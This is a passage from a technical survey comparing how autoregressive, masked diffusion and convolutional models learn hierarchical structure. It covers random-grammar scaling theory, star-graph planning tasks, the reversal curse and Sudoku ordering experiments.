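$$\tilde{C}^{(\ell)} \simeq \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{v^3 m^{2\ell-1}}}.$$

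Each further level adds one random rule on each of the two branches, which divides the correlation by $m$.

In a sample of $P$ strings, accidental correlations between two tokens have a size of about $1/(v\sqrt{P})$ and hide any real ones that are weaker. For the larger grammar, the theory gives these values:

| Distance from the last token | Lowest common latent | Typical correlation | Examples needed, $v m^{2\ell-1}$ | Last tokens still possible |
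|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | level 1 | 0.0068 | 64 | 4.7 |
| 2 to 3 | level 2 | 0.0017 | 1,024 | 2.0 |
| 4 to 7 | level 3 | 0.0004 | 16,384 | 1.4 |
| 8 to 15 | root | 0.0001 | 262,144 | 1.3 |

(The example counts leave out the factor $1/(1-f)$.) With 10,000 strings, accidental correlations are about 0.0006 in size. Only the three tokens just before the last one have larger correlations, so the network can use three of the fifteen tokens it reads. Cagnetta and Wyart call this the effective context window.

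The last column of the table gives the average number of tokens that could still complete the string once the network uses all the context up to that distance. Without context there are 16. The loss falls as this number falls. The same happens in the four-token grammar, where a, b and c are equally likely as the last token, which gives a loss of $\log 3 \approx 1.10$. Knowing the third token always leaves two equally likely candidates, so the loss drops to 0.69. The opening pair then determines the last token half of the time, which lowers the loss to 0.35.

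The theory therefore predicts that the loss falls in steps, staying roughly flat until the training set is large enough to reveal the next group of tokens and then dropping. In a deep grammar the steps blend into a power law, because each step takes about $m^2$ times as much data as the one before and leaves about a fraction $f$ of the wrong candidates. In the larger grammar, 16 times the data leaves a quarter of the wrong candidates, so the avoidable part of the loss falls roughly as $P^{-1/2}$.

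To use a long context efficiently, the network still has to group synonyms, as a denoiser does. Using pairs of tokens instead of single tokens weakens real and accidental correlations by the same factor, $\sqrt{m}$, so the thresholds don't change. By this reasoning, the network can find level-$k$ latents with about $v m^{2k+1}$ examples, which is 1,024, 16,384 and 262,144 for levels 1, 2 and 3 of the larger grammar.

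### Steps in the loss and in the activations

Cagnetta and Wyart tested the staircase prediction on three-layer transformers, using grammars with $v=32$, $s=2$, $L=3$ and either 8 or 11 synonyms. With 8 synonyms, the predicted thresholds are about 340, 22,000 and 1.4 million examples. The learning curves, averaged over eight grammars and initializations, dropped in steps whose positions and heights agreed qualitatively with the predictions.

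The network improved by using more distant tokens, rather than by making better use of nearby ones. When transformers could see only the last one, three or seven tokens, their loss at first followed the same curve as with a longer context, then leveled off at the expected step.

They also tested the layers of convolutional networks trained on grammars with the same settings as the larger grammar. A convolutional network slides small filters along its input, and here the filters matched the tree, as in the diffusion U-Net. The test used two kinds of edit to the input. The first kept a latent but chose a new rule for it, as when ab replaces ca. The second replaced the latent with a random one, as when bb replaces ca. If a layer stores only the latent, its output should change after the second edit but not the first.

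With little training data, the networks' activations changed about equally under both edits. As the training set grew, the deeper layers stopped responding to the change of rule but still responded to the change of latent. This happened first for low-level latents and later for higher ones, at about the training-set sizes where the loss dropped. (The very first layer can't achieve this. In the larger grammar, treating each latent's four strings alike would impose 48 conditions on the 32 weights of a linear filter.)

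A network can thus build the hidden tree by learning to predict a single token from those to its left, just as it can by learning to denoise. It is still an open question how the two methods compare in the resources they need.

### From random grammars to English text

Cagnetta and Wyart conjectured that the link between data and usable context holds for any text whose correlations fade with distance. They trained transformers to predict the last character of short passages from Shakespeare's plays and from Wikipedia. The loss leveled off at a training-set size that grew with the length of the passages. In Shakespeare, the correlation between two characters falls roughly as distance to the power −1.4, so the theory predicts that the data needed grows as context length to the power 2.8. Doubling the usable context should take about seven times as much text. When Cagnetta and Wyart rescaled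 the learning curves for different context lengths with this exponent, the curves coincided. Wikipedia gave a similar result with an exponent of 3.1.

These were small models that worked on characters and predicted only the last one. A follow-up by Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, uses ordinary autoregressive training, where every token is a target. It predicts how fast the loss falls with data from two properties of a text collection. One exponent, $\beta$, describes how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with the distance $n$ between them. The other, $\gamma$, describes how much a longer context helps:

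$$\|C(n)\| \sim n^{-\beta}, \qquad H_n - H_\infty \sim n^{-\gamma}.$$

Here $C(n)$ is the matrix of correlations between tokens $n$ places apart, and $\|C(n)\|$ is its largest singular value. $H_n$ is the entropy of the next token given the previous $n$ tokens. With $P$ training tokens, accidental correlations have a size of about $P^{-1/2}$, so the network can use contexts up to a length of about $n^* \sim P^{1/(2\beta)}$. If it has already learned to use everything within that distance, the remaining error comes from the tokens beyond it:

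$$\mathcal{L}(P) - H_\infty \sim (n^*)^{-\gamma} \sim P^{-\gamma/(2\beta)}.$$

The authors tested this on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They trained transformers modeled on GPT-2 and LLaMA from scratch.

| | $\beta$ | $\gamma$ | Predicted exponent, $\gamma/(2\beta)$ | Effect of doubling the data on the avoidable loss |
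|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 0.88 | 0.325 | 0.185 | 12% lower |
| WikiText | 0.94 | 0.265 | 0.141 | 9% lower |

The measured learning curves were consistent with both exponents. This agreement is stronger evidence than an ordinary curve fit because the formula has no adjustable parameters. The assumption about fast learning within the usable context also held where it could be tested. For contexts of up to 12 tokens, the loss approached its limit faster than the overall loss fell.

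Counting every possible context is infeasible, so $\gamma$ was estimated from the losses of trained models. This means the "statistics of the text" are partly measured with the kind of network whose behavior they are used to predict. That is probably not a serious problem, because different architectures gave consistent values, including Mamba, which isn't a transformer. The usable context in these experiments was also only a few tens of tokens. Commercial models train on trillions of tokens with contexts of more than 100,000, and it is unknown whether the same law holds at that scale.

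The theory also doesn't require a tree. Random grammars produce both power laws, but another process could too. The experiments are good evidence that autoregressive models use longer contexts as they get more data, but they provide much less evidence about whether the models group interchangeable phrases in the process.

The 2026 paper mentions one exception to its rule that learning stops where pairwise correlations become indistinguishable from noise. Convolutional networks can do better than transformers on random grammars.

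### Why convolutional networks need less data

Cagnetta and Wyart noticed the exception in 2024. On grammars with $v=64$, $m=8$ and $L=4$, a transformer's third drop in loss came at roughly the amount of data the theory predicted, but a convolutional network's came with noticeably less. They suspected that *weight sharing* was responsible. A convolutional network applies the same filter at every position, so a rule it learns in one place is available everywhere.

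This could save many examples in the larger grammar. The last token is token 16, and the nearest complete pair is tokens 13 and 14. Three rules separate that pair from the last token, so a network can group the pair's synonyms with about $vm^3$, or 1,024, examples. Tokens 9 and 10 are five rules away, and a network that learns about each position separately needs $vm^5$, or 16,384, examples to group the same strings there. For tokens 1 and 2, which are seven rules away, it needs 262,144.

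A convolutional network applies the same filter at every position, so once it has learned to group pairs at the end of the string, after 1,024 examples, it can convert all the other pairs into level-1 latents too. To find the level-2 latent above tokens 9 to 12, it can then use the correlation between a pair of level-1 latents and the last token. This skips one unknown rule and lowers the number of examples needed from $vm^5$ to $vm^4$, and the network skips more rules at higher levels of the tree.

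In 2025, Cagnetta and colleagues turned this idea into separate predictions for the two architectures and tested them on last-token prediction. For the larger grammar, the predictions are:

| Latents | Convolutional network, $v m^{k+2}$ | Transformer, $v m^{2k+1}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| Level 2 | 4,096 | 16,384 |
| Level 3 | 16,384 | 262,144 |

The experiments confirmed that convolutional networks improve faster with data. They follow the formula that Favero and colleagues derived for a diffusion model, whose U-Net is also convolutional. So a convolutional network needs about the same amount of data to predict one token from those to its left as to restore corrupted tokens throughout the string. At level 3, the diffusion U-Net has a sixteenfold advantage over the last-token transformer, but denoising isn't needed to explain it, because a convolutional network trained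 without denoising has the same advantage.

Besides sharing weights, these convolutional networks have the shape of the tree built in, as the U-Net does, whereas a transformer has to learn which tokens belong together. To separate the two advantages, Cagnetta and colleagues used *locally connected networks*, which combine the same tokens as a convolutional network but have separate weights at every position. The results support weight sharing as the source of the better scaling. The team also controlled for the optimizer, which had differed in the 2024 experiments (plain gradient descent for the convolutional networks and Adam for the transformers).

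Transformers do share some weights, since they apply the same matrices to every token. But they also add a learned code for each position, and how a token interacts with its neighbors depends on these codes. So a transformer can treat ca at the start of a string differently from ca near the end.

### What changes when every token is a target

A real autoregressive model predicts every token, which could change the data requirement. A transformer trained to predict only token 16 has to learn about tokens 9 and 10 from a target five rules away. Training on every token adds a target, token 11, that is only three rules away from that pair. By the same counting argument, about 1,024 examples should be enough to group synonyms at positions 9 and 10.

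This doesn't help equally at every position. After tokens 11 and 12, the next target is token 13, which belongs to another group of four and is five rules away. After tokens 7 and 8, the next target is token 9, which is in the other half of the string and seven rules away. If a transformer had to learn about every position separately, some pairs would still need as many examples as before. If it can transfer what it learns from one position to another, full autoregressive training might scale as well as a convolutional network. The figure of 262,144 examples is therefore a prediction for transformers trained on the last token, not for next-token prediction in general.

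Other experiments confirm that full autoregressive training can uncover a deep tree, though they don't measure how the required resources grow. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained transformers the size of the smallest GPT-2 on much harder grammars than the Random Hierarchy Model. Each rule produces two or three symbols, so a string can have up to 729 tokens and the tree varies from string to string. Most levels of the hardest grammars have only three symbols, which makes short stretches highly ambiguous. Even with the rules known, checking whether a string is valid requires dynamic programming, a method that combines the solutions of smaller problems.

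The models learned these grammars well. Given the first 50 tokens of a new string, they usually produced a valid ending. Their outputs were too diverse for memorization to explain.

The authors then tested whether the hidden symbols could be read from the last layer with a linear function. They did the same with DeBERTa, a transformer that learns to fill in masked tokens and can look in both directions. On the hardest grammar, the accuracies in percent were:

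| Level of the latent, counted from the tokens | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT with relative positions | 100 | 97.5 | 94.8 | 92.9 | 93.5 |
| DeBERTa | 100 | 99.6 | 96.3 | 84.0 | 77.5 |
| Untrained GPT | 71.3 | 49.9 | 44.6 | 59.1 | 68.6 |

The autoregressive model was clearly better near the root, and the masked model was slightly better at levels 2 and 3. The two differed little on three of the five hard grammars. If filling in gaps were generally the better way to find deep structure, one would expect the masked model to be better near the root.

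Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that a masked model can usually identify a missing token from the 20 or so tokens around it, so training gives it little incentive to learn the upper levels. This explanation is plausible for DeBERTa, because such models normally have most of each string visible. A masked diffusion model often has far fewer visible tokens, so the nearby ones would often not be enough to identify the missing token. We therefore can't assume the result holds for diffusion. The two models also differ in how attention works, and a linear readout can miss information that a network stores in another form.

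The same experiments show that the way a network encodes position can greatly affect a comparison meant to be about training objectives. All the GPT variants had the same objective, but on the hardest grammar the original version, with a separate code for each absolute position, ended up about ten times as far from the true distribution as the version that used relative positions (a divergence of 0.0046 per token against 0.0004). It even did worse than a variant whose attention averaged past tokens over windows of fixed lengths.

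Corrupted data also helped models trained to predict the next token, without a denoising objective. Models trained only on valid strings performed badly when the beginning of a string contained errors, but models trained with perturbations in 10% of the data were much more robust.

### Learning where the parts begin and end

In most of the grammars that Allen-Zhu and Li used, the network had to discover the boundaries between parts as well as the rules. How much data this takes is known only for a different task, predicting a string's root symbol. Parley and colleagues trained networks to do this on strings from their variable-tree grammars, each labeled with the correct root. They leave next-token prediction to future work.

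The theory describes an algorithm that measures how strongly each pair and each triple of neighboring tokens correlates with the root, averaged over all positions. Pairs that share a parent stand out when the vocabulary is large. Triples are harder to identify because a triple may correlate with the root only because it contains such a pair, so the algorithm first subtracts the pair's contribution. It then groups the remaining strings, replaces them with candidate latents, and repeats the procedure one level higher. Some candidates are wrong, but their effect provably disappears as the vocabulary grows.

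If each latent has $m_2$ rules for pairs and $m_3$ rules for triples, the amount of data needed grows as $v\, m_3\, m_2^{L-1}$ for a fixed depth. Convolutional networks followed this prediction at low, medium and high ambiguity. Transformers also followed it in the low-ambiguity experiments comparing the two architectures. At depth 3, the transformer needed more examples than the convolutional network, but by a roughly constant factor.

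Weight sharing changes the growth rate in last-token prediction but not here, probably because the root is equally far from every position. In last-token prediction, pairs near the end of the string are much easier to learn than those at the beginning, and a network that shares weights can exploit the easy ones. When the target is the root, there are no easy positions to start from. The disadvantage of transformers thus depends on the task and may not carry over to every form of token prediction.

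The order of learning may depend on the grammar too. In *Unraveling Syntax*, small transformers trained on artificial languages learned *subgrammars*, the smaller grammars inside a larger one, in parallel instead of mastering the simpler ones first. This does not necessarily contradict the staircase, because Cagnetta and Wyart compared fully trained networks that had seen different amounts of data, whereas the subgrammar experiments followed networks during training. Subgrammars can also occur side by side, while each level of a Random Hierarchy Model is built from the one below. *Unraveling Syntax* also proves that the language-modeling loss splits into contributions from the subgrammars, so the total loss can fall smoothly even when progress differs considerably between subgrammars.

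### Is it the objective or the architecture?

Results now cover several combinations of objective and architecture, including diffusion with transformers. *Transformer-Based Masked Diffusion Models Provably Learn Distributions with Latent Structure* (2026) considers data that can be approximated by mixtures of hidden Markov trees, in which each hidden state depends only on its parent. It proves that the statistical error depends polynomially on the sequence length, the vocabulary and the complexity of the hidden structure, and not on the number of possible sequences. This guarantee rules out exponential growth but doesn't give an exponent to compare with those in the other results.

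| Objective | Architecture | Predicted positions | Data | How the required data grows | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denoising with random replacements | Convolutional U-Net | all | random grammar | $v m^{k+2}$ for level $k$ | Favero and colleagues |
| Last-token prediction | Convolutional network | last | random grammar | $v m^{k+2}$ for level $k$ | Cagnetta and colleagues |
| Last-token prediction | Transformer | last | random grammar | $v m^{2k+1}$ for level $k$ | Cagnetta and colleagues |
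| Filling in masked tokens | Transformer | a random 15% | random grammar | $m^{L+1}$ for the whole tree | Korchinski and colleagues |
| Root classification | Convolutional network, transformer | root only | grammar with variable trees | $v\, m_3\, m_2^{L-1}$ for both | Parley and colleagues |
| Next-token prediction | Transformer | all | ambiguous grammars | not measured | Allen-Zhu and Li |
| Next-token prediction | Transformer | all | English text | $n^{2\beta}$ for a context of $n$ tokens | Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues |
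| Masked diffusion | Transformer | all masked tokens | mixtures of hidden Markov trees | polynomial upper bound | *Transformer-Based Masked Diffusion Models* |

On last-token prediction, replacing a transformer with a convolutional network lowers the exponent in the data requirement from $2k+1$ to $k+2$, so architecture alone can change how quickly that requirement grows. Training convolutional networks on denoising instead of last-token prediction leaves the exponent at $k+2$. For these networks, denoising has no scaling advantage, although it could still reduce the number of examples needed by a constant factor.

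For transformers, the objective seems to matter. The masked transformer in the experiments of Korchinski and colleagues needed data in proportion to $m^{L+1}$, while the theory for last-token prediction gives $m^{2L-1}$ for the highest latents. At depth 4 with four synonyms, the difference in exponents amounts to a factor of 16 in data. But the masked model predicts tokens throughout the string using context on both sides, while the last-token model predicts one token per string using only the tokens before it. Either difference could explain the masked model's better scaling. Full autoregressive training removes the first difference, because it also predicts tokens throughout the string.

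The obvious test is to train one transformer to predict every next token and an otherwise identical one as a masked diffusion model, using the same strings from the same random grammars. No one appears to have published this experiment. The comparison between GPT and DeBERTa comes closest, but it uses different grammars, different forms of attention and a masked model that isn't a diffusion model.

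*Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) compares the two kinds of model on real text, keeping the architecture and data pipeline the same and changing only the order in which they predict tokens. Researchers could run the same comparison on a random grammar at several values of $m$ and count how many examples each model needs to obey the rules at each level. If the counts grew with the same exponent in $m$ for both models, the apparent advantage of denoising on these grammars would come from architecture and the number of targets. A lower exponent for the diffusion model would point to something that left-to-right prediction lacks, most likely the context on the right.

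## Does learning to predict from both sides give a stronger signal?

A left-to-right model predicts each token from only the tokens before it, while a masked diffusion model can also use the tokens after it. But the diffusion model has to learn to predict each token from every possible subset of the others, and some of these predictions may be much harder than predicting the next token. Whether the benefit of the extra context outweighs this added difficulty depends on the structure of the data.

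### Left-to-right prediction is one order among many

Suppose we reveal the tokens of a string one at a time in a random order $\pi$, and ask the model to predict each token just before we reveal it. Averaged over strings and orders, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{order}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\,\pi}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{d} \log p_\theta\big(x_{\pi(i)} \mid x_{\pi(1)}, \dots, x_{\pi(i-1)}\big)\Big].$$

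This is the same as the masked diffusion loss, as Kim, Shah and colleagues (2025) prove in *Train for the Worst, Plan for the Best*. To see why, take a single task, predicting token $j$ while a particular set of $k$ tokens, including $j$, is hidden. It comes up in a random order if $j$ has the right place in the order, which has probability $1/d$, and if the other $k-1$ hidden tokens are exactly the ones still to come. In the masked loss, this set of masks has probability $t^k(1-t)^{d-k}$, and the loss divides by $t$. Averaging over $t$ gives

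$$\int_0^1 \frac{1}{t}\, t^k (1-t)^{d-k}\, dt = \frac{1}{d\binom{d-1}{k-1}},$$

which is also the probability of the task in a random order. The two losses are therefore equal for any network whose predictions depend only on the visible tokens.

The four tokens of the string cabb can be predicted in 24 different orders. From left to right, their probabilities multiply to 1/24. If we predict the second token first, then the third, first and fourth, the probabilities are 1/3, 1/4, 1/2 and 1, which also multiply to 1/24. The other 22 orders give the same product.

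An autoregressive model has $d$ tasks per string, and a masked model has $d \cdot 2^{d-1}$. The four-token grammar therefore gives 4 autoregressive tasks and 32 masked ones, and the larger grammar gives 16 and 524,288. The masked tasks include all the left-to-right ones, but these carry little weight. In the larger grammar, predicting token 9 from the first eight tokens has a weight of 1 in autoregressive training and about 1/103,000 in masked training. A masked model can do this task well only if what it learns from one pattern of masks carries over to others.

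Karami and Ghodsi (2026) put the identity to practical use in *Auto-Regressive Masked Diffusion Models*. They sort the tokens by the order in which the diffusion model would reveal them, which turns masked diffusion into block-by-block autoregressive prediction. One network can then train on left-to-right and random orders together.

### What the right-hand context adds

In the four-token grammar, a denoiser also learns to predict the first token from the last pair:

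| Last pair | Hidden parent | First token a | First token b | First token c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ab or ca | A | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| bb or ac | B | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| cc or ba | C | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

These context vectors encourage the denoiser to group ab with ca at the end of the string. Left-to-right training does not encourage this grouping, because nothing is left to predict after the last pair. The left-to-right model must learn which pairs can appear there, but no target depends on recognizing that ab and ca both stand for A in that position.

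The larger grammar has 14 latents below the root. For 11 of them, a left-to-right model reads every token under the latent and still has later tokens to predict. The exceptions are the latents above the last pair, the last four tokens and the last half of the string. So the network gets plenty of training in recognizing low-level latents, and can apply it to the last pair if it shares what it learns between positions. At level 3, it gets this training for only one of the two latents.

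A left-to-right model can learn the full distribution, but to fill a gap it would have to compare the probabilities of whole strings. For example, four equally likely strings end in bb (abbb, acbb, bbbb and cabb), and two of them start with a, which gives the probability of 1/2 in the table. A denoiser is trained to predict the beginning of the string directly from the end, so it also learns the representations needed for that prediction.

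### Paths that are easy only backward

The best-known case against left-to-right training uses a puzzle from *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024). Each graph is a star, with several arms of equal length leading out from a central node. The model reads the edges in shuffled order, along with the central node and a goal at the end of one arm, and has to write out the path from the center to the goal. The only decision is which arm to enter. Working backward from the goal makes this easy, since each node on the way to the center has just one predecessor.

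In normal autoregressive training, the model is given the correct path so far when it predicts the next node. After the first step, it can look up the one edge that leads outward from the current node, without using the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's cues. Once the network has learned the cheat, only the first step can train it to trace the path back from the goal. That step doesn't reward a partly correct trace, because a single wrong lookup usually makes the answer no better than a guess.

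After training on 200,000 graphs of each shape, a small transformer, a pretrained GPT-2 Large and a Mamba model fit the training data perfectly. But on new graphs of the same shape, they chose the right arm no more often than chance, or about 20% of the time with five arms. When given a random first step, they almost always followed that arm to its end. Training them to write the path backward solved the problem, even for small models without pretraining. Hiding the correct path from the input and making the model predict all of it at once also worked, but only on some of the easier graphs.

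Diffusion models do much better with similar training. In *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026), an autoregressive model stayed near 20% on graphs with five arms of length five, while a standard masked diffusion model reached nearly 100%, although its training was unstable.

However, the autoregressive model can succeed with more data. In *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks*, Trainin, Abend and colleagues (2026) trained both kinds of model on up to 50 million fresh examples, using the same transformer except for the autoregressive model's causal attention. Both could reach near-perfect accuracy, but the amount of data the autoregressive model needed grew much faster with the size of the graph. Training on the edge list as well as the path was crucial for the autoregressive model.

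The diffusion model filled in the path backward from the goal, so it only had to look up one edge at a time. Trainin and colleagues changed the task and confirmed that this explained its advantage. When both models had to write the path backward, they needed about the same amount of data. The same was true when both had to predict only the first step, which left the diffusion model without intermediate answers to use. The researchers conclude that the diffusion model had found an efficient shortcut and had not learned to look ahead. It's unclear whether the model would keep its advantage on problems that are equally hard in both directions.

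The activations also complicate the idea that denoising finds structure that next-token prediction misses. The autoregressive model's activations encoded how far each node was from the center. The diffusion model's activations contained much less of this information, presumably because its method didn't require a map of the whole graph.

Several changes to training make the task learnable without diffusion. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) reports perfect accuracy on star graphs with five arms of length five when the model also predicts the order in which later tokens will appear. Predicting the next few tokens with four separate output heads was not enough. In *Multi-Token Prediction Needs Registers* (2025), GPT-2 solves several star graphs after fine-tuning with another look-ahead objective. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact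 World Models* (2025), a model trained to predict its own next internal state also solves several.

Scale alone helps only modestly. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) trained models to name only the first node, without written reasoning, using graphs of a single depth at a time. A transformer with 1.6 million parameters learned to handle three steps, and fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B handled five. GPT-5.4, which the researchers could test only with examples in the prompt, handled seven. Models trained to write out the backward search solved 20 steps, the most the researchers tested, after just 20 updates. So a language model that reasons in text can avoid the problem by generating the path backward before it answers.

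### Planning a token that comes last

Star graphs become easy for an autoregressive model if it is trained to produce the path in reverse. In *Roll the dice & look before you leap*, Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025) looked for milder cases and for tasks where no reordering helps. In their sibling task, a hidden graph links each parent to a set of children, and each training string lists two children followed by their shared parent. The model must generate new combinations of this kind.

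The natural method is to choose the parent first and then two of its children. With 10 parents of 100 children each, a learner that does this needs to discover only 1,000 parent-child links. But a left-to-right model can predict the parent by looking up which one the two children share, which is another Clever Hans cheat. Nagarajan and colleagues argue that the model then learns to predict the second child directly from the first, which could require seeing nearly all of the roughly 100,000 pairs of siblings.

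The grouping theory suggests that this estimate is too pessimistic. Siblings have identical context vectors because the same children can follow each one, so a network could group them without seeing every pair. Still, next-token prediction did much worse in the experiments. The researchers measured the share of generated strings that were valid, distinct and absent from the training set. For Gemma, a language model with 2 billion parameters, training to predict all tokens at once raised this share nearly fivefold on the sibling task and on a similar triangle task. A diffusion model with 90 million parameters also scored up to five times as high as a GPT-2 of similar size.

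Reversing the strings wouldn't help on the triangle task, or on two others in which the model lists the edges of a circle or a line in scrambled order, because these tasks have no natural first token. The diffusion model did better on these too. Nagarajan and colleagues expect the gap to shrink with more training data, which would make it a difference in sample complexity. They also found that small transformers gained little or nothing from predicting all the tokens at once.

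### Facts learned in one direction

A related failure occurs in ordinary language. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on statements about invented celebrities. When the statements put the description before the name, the largest model could supply the name from the description 96.7% of the time, but the description from the name only 0.1% of the time. When the name came first, the model could supply the description from the name 50.0% of the time, but never the name from the description. In that reverse test, it gave the correct name no higher probability than a random one. GPT-4 showed a similar pattern with real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given those parents, it could name the celebrity child only 33% of the time.

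The models had no trouble reversing a statement that appeared in the prompt. The curse affects only facts stored in the weights.

Autoregressive models can learn both directions if the training data include both. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained on each text forward and backward, keeping names intact, and greatly improved performance on reversed questions. A masked copy of the text can serve the same purpose. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, compared this method with a masked language model that reads in both directions. Their models saw many facts in both orders and had to reverse others that they had seen in only one. Ordinary next-token training scored close to zero. The other accuracies, in percent, were:

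| Facts | Masked language model | Next-token model with a masked copy | First entity never a target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial symbols | 100 | 99.5 | 0 |
| Comparisons of nonsense words | 60.2 | 16.7 | 0 |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4 | 45.0 | 0 |

In the last two rows, the masked model was BERT-Large and the next-token model was the much larger Gemma-3 4B, so comparing the two columns doesn't isolate the effect of the objective. The last column is the most informative because it shows that two-sided context doesn't help if the model is never trained to predict the entity that comes first.

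Even this target doesn't fully explain why masked diffusion models do better. Masking the first word of "A is B" trains the model to predict A from a B on its right, whereas the reversed question puts B on the left. Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, trace the transfer to shared weights. In a one-layer model with relative positions, B adds

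$$\alpha_{i,j}\, Y_{A,B}$$

to the score of A, where $i$ is the masked position and $j$ is the position of B. The attention weight $\alpha_{i,j}$ depends on the positions, but the stored association $Y_{A,B}$ doesn't. Training with B on the right therefore strengthens an association that the model can also use when B is on the left. The proof that attention reaches B in both arrangements relies on idealized assumptions, but LLaDA and another large masked diffusion model, Dream, show the patterns that the theory predicts.

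A model can share an association across positions without having a single representation of the fact. Coda-Forno and colleagues found that the activations for predicting B from A were far from those for predicting A from B, and they found no simple linear relation between them that was specific to reversals. Two-sided training seems to have added a second representation of the same fact, so better reversal may not be evidence of deeper structure.

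### The cost of random orders

Some of the additional tasks in masked training are extremely hard. Kim and colleagues consider strings in which some tokens are random and the rest are simple functions of them. Generating the random tokens first is easy, but recovering them from a few of the other tokens can be very hard. For example, the random tokens could be the colors of points, and the other tokens could show which pairs of points differ in color. With five colors and between about 13.2 and 16 such pairs per point, the visible tokens contain information about the colors, but no known efficient algorithm can extract it. Assuming a conjecture from statistical physics, Kim and colleagues prove that masked training on data of this general kind encounters such problems with substantial probability.

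This difficulty doesn't arise in the Random Hierarchy Model, because belief propagation works efficiently on its trees. Two-sided training may therefore look better on these grammars than it would on data with many interlocking constraints.

English text seems moderately harder to predict in other orders than from left to right. Kim and colleagues trained transformers that each predicted text in one fixed order, and the models did worse the further their order was from left to right. A masked diffusion model they tested also did better from left to right, with a loss of 3.17 per token compared with 3.25 in random orders. They suggest that training on many related tasks partly makes up for the difficulty of the individual tasks.

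A masked model can also avoid hard predictions when it generates, by filling in the easy positions first. On Sudoku, Kim and colleagues compared three ways of choosing the next cell without changing the trained model:

| Model | Parameters | Puzzles solved | Harder puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive, no information about order | 42 million | 9.7% | not reported |
| Autoregressive, taught a solving order | 42 million | 87.2% | 32.6% |
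| Masked diffusion, random cell | 6 million | 6.9% | 3.6% |
| Masked diffusion, highest probability | 6 million | 18.5% | 9.4% |
| Masked diffusion, largest margin | 6 million | 89.5% | 49.9% |

The margin is the difference between the probabilities of the two most likely digits. It works better than the highest probability because a cell that is almost certainly a 3 or a 7 can have a fairly high top probability even when the two digits are about equally likely. The harder puzzles require strategies that the training puzzles didn't.

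On Zebra puzzles, where the solver uses a list of clues to match people with attributes, the masked model solved 76.9% when it filled in answers in random order and about 98% with either of the other ordering rules. An autoregressive model solved 80.3% without information about order and 91.2% with it. The masked model had learned enough to do well on both kinds of puzzle, but on Sudoku a random order kept it from using most of what it had learned. The comparison with autoregressive models therefore reflects both the training signal and the freedom to choose an order.

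### More context or more targets?

Masked training also differs from next-token training in that the network predicts all the missing tokens at once. In *Reasoning with Latent Tokens in Diffusion Language Models*, He, Welleck and Fried (2026) tested whether this matters by preventing the masked positions from exchanging information. Accuracy fell from 80.2% to 68.1% on Sudoku and from 96.9% to 71.5% on Zebra puzzles. The network was evidently using its provisional guesses for other cells to work out the next one. The paper calls the positions that hold these guesses "latent tokens", which are unrelated to the latents of a grammar.

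They then gave an autoregressive model the same ability. The new model sees the beginning of a string followed by masks, and learns to predict every masked token. When generating, it keeps only the next token and discards its other guesses. It still works from left to right and never sees a real token to the right of its target. The accuracies, in percent, were:

| Model | Generating Sudoku boards | Solving Sudoku | Zebra | Countdown |
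|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary autoregressive | 27.4 | 5.5 | 54.7 | 2.6 |
| Autoregressive with several targets | 78.3 | 53.6 | 68.8 | 8.6 |
| Masked diffusion, random order | 40.5 | 12.1 | 26.6 | 17.9 |
| Masked diffusion, most probable position first | 86.4 | 80.2 | 96.9 | 27.3 |

The Countdown task is to find a calculation that turns five given numbers into a target number. Predicting several tokens improved the autoregressive model on all four tasks, and it overtook the randomly ordered diffusion model on three of them. The diffusion model was still best when it could choose its order. It then scored 80.2% on Sudoku, far above the 18.5% that Kim and colleagues measured with the same kind of rule on puzzles from the same source. The exact numbers therefore depend on details of the setup.

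The improvement came from the additional targets rather than from the extra computation that the additional positions allow. He et al. tested this on 36-by-36 Sudoku boards. When they trained the network to predict up to 128 tokens at a time, the quality of its boards rose steadily with the number of targets and approached that of masked diffusion. When they kept the additional positions but trained the network to predict only the next token, quality fell as they added more positions.

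On these puzzles, a model that reads only from the left can get much of the apparent advantage of two-sided context. The same may be true of random grammars. Training a left-to-right model on them with several targets would separate the effect of the context from the effect of the number of targets.

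## Would predicting internal representations beat both?

Diffusion and autoregressive models both learn by comparing their outputs with tokens from the data. A third kind of training, *latent prediction*, instead compares a network's output with the network's own internal representation of a part missing from the input. Examples include data2vec and the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), which Yann LeCun proposed in 2022. Korchinski and colleagues found that, on random grammars, the amount of data this kind of training needs hardly grows with the depth of the tree.

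### Why tokens are weak targets

A diffusion U-Net forms latents as it learns and uses them to interpret the context. But its targets are still tokens, and a token contains little information about the latents far above it in the hierarchy.

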